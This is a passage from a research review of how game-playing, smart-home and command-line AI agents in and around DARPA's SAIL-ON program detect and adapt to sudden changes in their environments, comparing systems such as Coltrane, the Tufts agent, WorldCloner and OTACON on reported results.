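Using the new rule, the agent simulates a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the position it reaches. Short simulations also limit the damage if the agent is wrong about what changed.

In the blind evaluation, which covered more than 60 novelties and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, the agent detected the novelty in every trial in eight of nine categories, with no false positives. In the ninth category, hard relation novelties, it detected 80%. Some of these show up only after a particular action, such as building on a complete green color group, which the agent might never own. The agent's win rate was 1.22 to 1.50 times the baseline agent's normal rate of 65% before the novelty was introduced, and 1.13 to 1.52 times that rate afterward.

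These scores do not test the logic program directly. It ran too slowly, so the team substituted Python code for the evaluation. The clearest evidence that novelty handling helped comes from the team's own comparison of the agent with and without it:

| Novelty | Games won with novelty handling | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

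### Coltrane

In Monopoly, a new price can have many explanations. Perhaps only one property has become dearer, or perhaps every price on the board has doubled. Coltrane, from Charles River Analytics, keeps several such explanations and lets later observations decide between them. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, a 2022 symposium paper, describe the process:

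1. Coltrane stores its knowledge as probabilistic programs, which are programs with partly random output. One program generates die rolls from 1 to 6 with equal probability. A more general program above it generates other possible dice.
2. As observations arrive, Coltrane updates its confidence in each stored hypothesis using Bayes' rule. A hypothesis gains confidence if it made the observation more probable than its rivals did.
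3. The truth may be none of the stored hypotheses. If statistical tests show that all of them fit the data badly, Coltrane reports novelty.
4. It writes new hypotheses by making small changes to old ones, on the assumption that most novelties alter only a small part of the environment.
5. It plans with its best current explanation and keeps revising that explanation as it plays.

How fast this works depends on the change. If one die shows an 8, that immediately rules out the normal hypothesis. A loaded die takes longer to detect. Suppose it favors the numbers 1 to 3, and 8 of the first 10 rolls are low. This is weak evidence, because a fair die produces at least that many low rolls about 5% of the time. If 32 of the first 40 rolls are low, the evidence is much stronger, because a fair die would produce at least that many in only about one of every 11,000 sets of 40 rolls.

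If the price of Boardwalk doubles, Coltrane generates hypotheses that each combine a group of properties (Boardwalk alone, its color group, the whole board) with a group of amounts (the purchase price alone, all rents and prices). The hypotheses that prices doubled across the color group or the board are ruled out if Park Place still has its old price. A single rent payment on Boardwalk can then show whether its rents have doubled too. Changes to the board's layout have so many possible explanations that Coltrane sometimes tracks thousands of them.

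Coltrane plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly picks a promising line of play, adds a move, simulates what follows, and uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. In Monopoly it stops each simulation after 100 game actions, roughly 10 to 20 turns, and looks up the expected cash flow from that position in a table. It recalculates the table when it works out what a novelty has changed, so a property whose rents are now high becomes attractive without retraining.

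Loyall and colleagues first tested Coltrane on 11 Monopoly novelties of their own. It characterized eight of them within four games. It needed 25 games to characterize changed dice odds and 100 for a switch to a single die. It never detected an increase in the cost of repair cards.

Over 100 games with each of 11 novelties, Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain came from two large changes. Detection raised wins from 43 to 64 when the red properties fell to a quarter of their price and their rents rose tenfold, and from 39 to 61 when Boardwalk grew to cover 10 spaces. The other nine novelties together added only 18 wins in 900 games. With three of them, Coltrane won slightly fewer games with detection on, though those differences could easily be due to chance.

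The blind evaluation ran about 120 trials of 20 games in each of two environments. In Monopoly, Coltrane detected 66% of the novelties, usually within one game when it did. It won 50.0% of games before the change and 51.8% after it. The difference is within the standard error of 3.6 points, so its performance held steady without clearly improving. The evaluation did not include a version of Coltrane without detection, so it is unclear how much adaptation contributed.

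Coltrane did worse in Polycraft, where it detected 64% of the novelties but finished the pogo stick in only 34% of the changed games. The team's own tests suggest why. Coltrane detected all eight practice novelties perfectly. It usually scored about 173,000, compared with 178,000 when it had an axe in its inventory and 163,000 when it had only a recipe for one. But its score fell to zero when fences surrounded the trees or when the arena's outer wall changed to a different kind of block. The new wall made no difference to the task, so an agent that didn't try to explain it could have carried on as before. But the wall seems to have given Coltrane so many new objects to form hypotheses about that the planner ran out of time.

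The journal version, *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to environment models written in an ordinary programming language. Coltrane now looks for small edits to that code. Loyall and colleagues report that it returned to its earlier level of performance or higher in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. According to Holder and colleagues, the demonstrations used Monopoly and VizDoom.

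### Keeping several repairs open

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tested whether it is worth keeping more than one explanation, using 24 simulated devices. A task on each device has two stages, and each stage accepts only some combinations of four on/off settings. The controller starts with a wrong model of both stages and six observations of each, and several corrections to the model can fit those observations. If an attempt fails, a backup finishes the job at a cost of 8.

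GPT-6 Astra proposed one correction for each of the 48 stages and got 16 exactly right. Hwang and Won compared a controller that relied entirely on these corrections with one that gave them half the weight and split the other half evenly among all the corrections that fitted. Over 1,536 separate tasks, the second controller's costs were 2.1% lower. Its total cost was lower on 8 devices and higher on 9.

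In one task, the hedging controller estimated only a 28% chance that the second stage of a lower-cost route would work, so it preferred the backup. A test with a cost of 1 showed that the stage would work. The route then cost 3.25, for a total of 4.25 instead of 8.

The result changed when each device did 64 jobs in a row and the controller learned from every outcome. Ignoring GPT-6 Astra's proposals and treating all the fitting corrections as equally likely now gave a lower total cost than favoring the AI repairs, 7,960 against 8,500. The controller that favored the AI repairs chose the backup more often and so tried fewer routes. As a result, its ordinary work exposed only 16 of the 32 wrong repairs, compared with 30 for the other controller. Buying diagnostic tests reduced the total cost of favoring the AI repairs to 8,069.

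This problem is much easier than a SAIL-ON trial. The controller allowed for errors in its model from the start, the true correction was always on a finite list, and nothing changed while it ran, so there was no novelty to detect.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) applies a related idea to service robots with incomplete models. The robot treats each proposed addition to its model as uncertain and checks it while pursuing its goal. This raised success rates in simulation and on real robots, for both symbolic planners and planners based on language models. The paper focuses on filling gaps in a model, whereas a SAIL-ON agent had to notice that its model had stopped working.

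### Repair by language model

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested how well language models could repair 12 standard planning models that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or deleting conditions and effects of actions. These repairs change the model's structure, unlike HYDRA's.

In one version of the test, the language model was given only the damaged planning model and had to infer from the names what each action should do. In the other, it was also given the test plans. The plans did not improve the best F1 score, but they helped one language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reach the highest pass rate, an average of 92% of tests. On one of the 12 planning models, even the best repairs passed only 6% of the tests. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher warn that, because the benchmark is public, the language models may have been trained on the original planning models. They recommend having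 a language model suggest repairs and a symbolic program guarantee that the tests pass.

Names are a much less reliable guide after a novelty. In this benchmark, the planning model is wrong but the world behaves as the names suggest. In a SAIL-ON trial, the planning model was right until the world changed. An action called "pay jail fine" keeps its name when the fine drops from $50 to $23, so a language model that relied on names and its knowledge of Monopoly would probably set the fine back to $50.

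## How did learning and statistical methods handle novelty?

A planning agent can repair its model only in terms that its designers gave it. A reinforcement learning agent can find a solution by trial and error that nobody described in advance, but it usually needs far more practice than a SAIL-ON trial allows. Some teams reduced the practice needed by using learning only where planning had failed, or by letting the agent practice in a simulation it had built itself. Others used statistics to detect the change and then retrained on new data.

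### Planning first, learning as a last resort

The Tufts University agent predicts what should happen next and treats a wrong prediction as a sign of novelty. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024). The agent keeps facts and rules about Polycraft in a knowledge base and uses them to plan with Metric-FF, the planner OpenMIND also used. A separate neural network, trained on normal games, predicts what the other characters will do. If a rival starts mining diamonds unusually early, the network gives that action a very low probability, and the agent reports novelty.

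The agent's response depends on what went wrong:

- If it meets a new object or character, it spends a limited time trying familiar actions on it. When the pogo-stick recipe began to require gold, the agent broke a gold block, found gold in its inventory and added the action to its model.
- If a condition for the next action no longer holds, perhaps because a rival took the materials, it updates its facts and plans again.
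- If an action has some unexpected effects, it rewrites the description of that action and plans again.
- If an action has no effect at all, it may repeat the action, try it while holding a new object, or try related actions. If nothing works, it starts a reinforcement learner.

This agent can therefore add actions and effects to its planning model, whereas HYDRA could change only the values.

The team had already published the learner separately. As Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, explain, it works as follows:

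1. The agent carries out its plan until an action fails to have its expected effect.
2. The learner takes over and tries out actions. It earns 1,000 points for getting past the failed step to a state from which the planner can finish the task. It loses 350 points if it gets past the step but leaves no way to finish, for instance by using up materials. Every other move costs one point.
3. Its exploration favors new objects, new actions and the action that failed, on the assumption that the novelty caused the failure.
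4. Once it succeeds often enough, the agent stores the learned policy, uses it whenever that action fails, and returns to the plan.

The learner only has to solve the step that failed, not the whole task. The team tested this in its own simplified grid version of the pogo-stick task, comparing it with two reinforcement learning agents that had mastered the normal task and kept learning after the change. The table compares one of the three versions of RAPid-Learn with the faster of these agents.

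| Novelty | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | RAPid-Learn: success afterward | Comparison agent: steps to adapt | Comparison agent: success afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | 95% | Never adapted | – |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
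| The crafting table is on fire and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees yield planks only when scraped | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

When both agents adapted, RAPid-Learn was 10 to 44 times faster. But it did worse than the comparison agent on scraping, where a version without the guided exploration in step 3 reached 96% after only 1,720 steps. Every novelty in the experiment made the original plan fail. RAPid-Learn would not react to a change that only opened an easier route, because the original plan would still work and nothing would start the learner.

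A DARPA grant paid for part of this work. The acknowledgment does not mention SAIL-ON, and the preprint of the 2024 paper lists no funder, but Tufts was one of the program's agent teams.

### The Tufts agent in Polycraft

Evaluators tested the full Tufts agent on 288 novelties in Polycraft, with three trials of 50 games for each. The developers knew about 216 of them while building the agent, and the evaluators kept the other 72 hidden.

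| Version of the agent | Detected: all novelties | Detected: hidden only | Pogo stick crafted: all novelties | Pogo stick crafted: hidden only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and exploration | 83.3% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 57.1% |
| Same, plus prediction of other characters | 86.1% | 89.5% | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Same, plus reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 81.0% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| Same, plus both | 88.7% | 89.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |

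The test was blind only for the hidden novelties. These all came from the program's third phase, so the lower completion rates may reflect harder types of novelty as well as the fact that the developers didn't know about them in advance.

Reinforcement learning raised the completion rate by a few points. The version with both additions detected the most novelties but crafted the fewest pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner's exploration disturbed the other characters, whose unusual reactions then triggered more exploration. They did not test this explanation, and they ran each version only once. But the version with both additions did worse than the plain one in eight of the ten novelty categories.

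The learner helped more on four novelties that the team had designed so that no other part of the agent could solve them. The completion rate rose from 0% to 59% in the best case and from 5% to 10% in the weakest. The learner also found some odd solutions. In Polycraft, when a new species of birch yielded no rubber, the agent without the learner succeeded only if it happened to choose an oak. The learner chopped down all the birches, which left the planner with only oaks.

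The evaluators also ran a standard planner with no mechanism for novelty. Its performance fell significantly after the changes, but the paper doesn't give the figures, so it is hard to tell how much the Tufts agent gained from handling novelty.

### Rehearsing in a learned model

An agent can also adapt with less practice in the real environment if it can practice in a model of the changed environment. Two papers from the Georgia Institute of Technology developed this idea. Neither names a funder or mentions SAIL-ON, so they do not establish that the team took part in the program.

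In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), Peng, Balloch and Riedl built a Monopoly agent around a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "Boardwalk costs $400". A second graph holds the rules of the game. The agent reports novelty when a supposedly fixed fact or rule changes. To detect a change in the dice, it has to observe rolls until it is confident that the odds have shifted.

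Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute tested the agent on variants of Monopoly that they kept secret. It detected 73.8% of the novelties and raised no false alarms. Its win rate did not always drop when it missed a novelty, so some of the missed changes may not have required a new strategy.

The graph also supplied information to the neural network that chose the agent's moves. In the team's own experiment, some properties suddenly cost $1,499 or stopped earning rent. The agent's win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%. Retraining brought it back to about 50%, and a version without the graph took noticeably longer to recover. Peng and colleagues also wanted the agent to rehearse whole games with its rule graph between real moves, but in this paper they tested only how well the graph predicted the next state of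 the game. Its predictions were much better than random guesses but never consistently perfect.

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested rehearsal in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*. Their agent, WorldCloner, learns symbolic rules of the normal environment, each with a set of conditions, an action and an effect. A rule starts from a single observation, such as stepping forward from one square and ending up on the next. The rule widens when the same thing happens elsewhere, and splits if the agent walks into a wall.

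WorldCloner's rules stay fixed after training until the same rule fails twice in a row. It then reports novelty and starts correcting its rules. Next, it retrains its policy on 60% real experience and 40% "imagination", the team's term for experience simulated with the new rules. The agent did not fully recover when the share of simulated experience was larger.

The team compared WorldCloner with two other reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. PPO learns only from real experience. DreamerV2 learns a neural model of the environment and trains its policy entirely inside that model. The figures are the real steps each agent needed to come within 5% of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

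| Novelty | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed fewer real steps than PPO every time. DreamerV2 was faster still with the new key, but it made over 200 times as many policy updates.

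WorldCloner could correct a rule after as little as one observation, but it took up to a million steps to change its behavior. A learned policy has to change gradually, whereas a planner such as HYDRA can use a corrected rule in its next plan.

An agent can miss a change if its learned behavior keeps it from encountering that change, as happened with the safe lava. Before the lava became safe, every agent had learned to take a long route around it. That route still worked afterward, so an agent that kept to it would never discover the shortcut across the lava. DreamerV2 trained for 2.5 million more steps without finding the shortcut. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its imagined practice kept reinforcing the old route. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut through small random variations in their behavior, but only after more than 25,000 steps.

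Balloch and colleagues warn that an agent may never encounter a novelty off its path if it always follows its old best policy. The warning applies to planning agents too. HYDRA starts repairing its model when a prediction turns out wrong, and an agent that never goes near the lava makes no wrong predictions about it. The Tufts agent deliberately investigates new objects, but this lava looked the same as before. Balloch and colleagues call for agents that sometimes explore to check for novelty. These checks take time, and they can be dangerous because the lava will usually still be deadly.

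### OTACON

OTACON, described in a 2025 paper from Washington State University and the company Redpoll, is an add-on to a program that identifies what a smart home's resident is doing. OTACON doesn't choose actions. It first builds a probability model of normal sensor data. The model groups measurements that tend to vary together and sorts records into categories, with no fixed limit on the number of groups or categories.

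For each new record x, OTACON then calculates the surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the record is under the normal model $\hat{A}$:

$$S(x) = -\log p(x \mid \hat{A})$$

As an invented example, suppose a common record, such as movement in the kitchen at breakfast, has a probability of 0.2, and a rare one, such as the same movement at 3 a.m., has a probability of 0.001. Using natural logarithms, their surprisals are 1.6 and 6.9. One sleepless night could explain a single rare record. But if rare records rise from their usual fifth of the data to half, the average surprisal rises from 2.7 to 4.3 and stays there.

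A second program checks for lasting shifts of this kind and estimates when each began. If accuracy has dropped, OTACON retrains the activity classifier on records from after that point. Early versions that retrained on new records alone did badly, so the team switched to a queue in which new records replace old ones.

The program's 200-day smart-home trials covered all eight types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, such as one, two or three visitors. Some of the data were synthetic, made to resemble the real recordings. Washington State ran the test environment and co-wrote the paper, but OTACON's developers did not learn what the novelties were until after the evaluation. DARPA and other agencies funded the work.

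Holder and colleagues also ran a conventional drift test on the same trials. It compares each sensor feature's recent values with earlier ones and reports a change once 60% of the features have shifted. In the table, PTI is SAIL-ON's measure comparing an agent with a baseline agent after the change, where 0.5 is a tie.

| Novelty | OTACON: detected | OTACON: false positives | Drift test: detected | Drift test: false positives | OTACON: PTI |
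|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors | 17% | 0% | 22% | 78% | 0.51 |
| Routine jumps ahead | 94% | 3% | 12% | 88% | 0.53 |
| Another person's behavior | 90% | 2% | 89% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Sensors in one room go dead | 17% | 1% | 37% | 63% | 0.51 |
| Visitors | 91% | 9% | 87% | 14% | 0.60 |
| Cold triggers motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 90% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Resident pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 28% | 72% | 0.54 |
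| Activities speed up | 22% | 0% | 29% | 71% | 0.52 |

OTACON was much less prone to false alarms on most types of novelty. It usually missed extra sensors, dead sensors and faster activities, and took an average of 48 to 103 days to detect them when it did. Holder and colleagues point out that these changes barely affected accuracy, so the agent had little need to adapt. Detecting them might still matter to someone relying on the system, for example if every sensor in the bedroom had stopped working.

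The drift test clearly did better on cold-weather novelties. It detected more of them, raised slightly fewer false alarms and took about 30 days instead of 37. Cold made motion sensors throughout the house fire at random, which suits a test that counts how many features have shifted.

When visitors were in the house, OTACON's PTI was 0.60, meaning it was about 1.5 times as accurate as the baseline agent. But the baseline never retrained, and OTACON's classifier had extra tuning that often made it more accurate even before the change. A tougher comparison was with a classifier that retrained after every day and received correct answers from the start. OTACON did nearly as well as this classifier on most novelties and did better when another person's behavior entered the data.

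A rise in surprisal shows that the data have changed, but not what caused the change or how an agent should respond. OTACON can adapt because the environment gives it correct answers for some of its predictions once it reports novelty, but an agent in Polycraft gets no list of correct actions. The Tufts team ran into this problem with a detector for unfamiliar images. The detector caught 56.6% of the novelties, with false positives in 34.1% of trials, but its output showed only that a scene looked unusual. The planner could do little with that, so the team did not score this version on crafting pogo sticks.

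### Language models at the command line

By September 2026, when Singh and colleagues published their study of novelty, researchers were testing general-purpose language models that write and run commands on a computer. These agents have no explicit planning model to repair, and their assumptions about how computers normally work come from their training.

The study used an automated pipeline called AGNI to find and break those assumptions. GPT-5.5 first solved a task, and AGNI identified something the solution relied on, such as permission to write files in a certain folder. AGNI then changed the environment, for instance by making the folder read-only, but did not change the instructions or the test for success. It kept the changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked.

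Singh and colleagues tested seven language models on 345 pairs of normal and changed tasks from three collections, giving each model five attempts at each task. Average success was lower on the changed tasks in all three collections, falling from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

Models that did better on normal tasks did not reliably adapt better to changed ones. In the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the normal tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4%. On the changed tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2%.

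When the instructions described the change, the language models recovered 72% of the lost success on average. But failure to notice the change was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both detected a change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker language models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

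Training on changed tasks helped a small language model, Qwen3-8B, solve more of them. It solved 11.1% of the changed test tasks after training on normal tasks alone, 29.5% when half its training tasks contained changes, and 37.9% when it also learned to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing. The test tasks were new to the model, but AGNI had generated the changes for both training and testing, so this was a weaker test than SAIL-ON's blind evaluation.

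Singh and colleagues cite the Tufts agent and Coltrane but did not test any SAIL-ON agent, and their scores are not comparable with the program's. In their study, the change was present from the start of a task and each attempt was independent, so an agent had no normal episodes beforehand and no later episodes to recover in.
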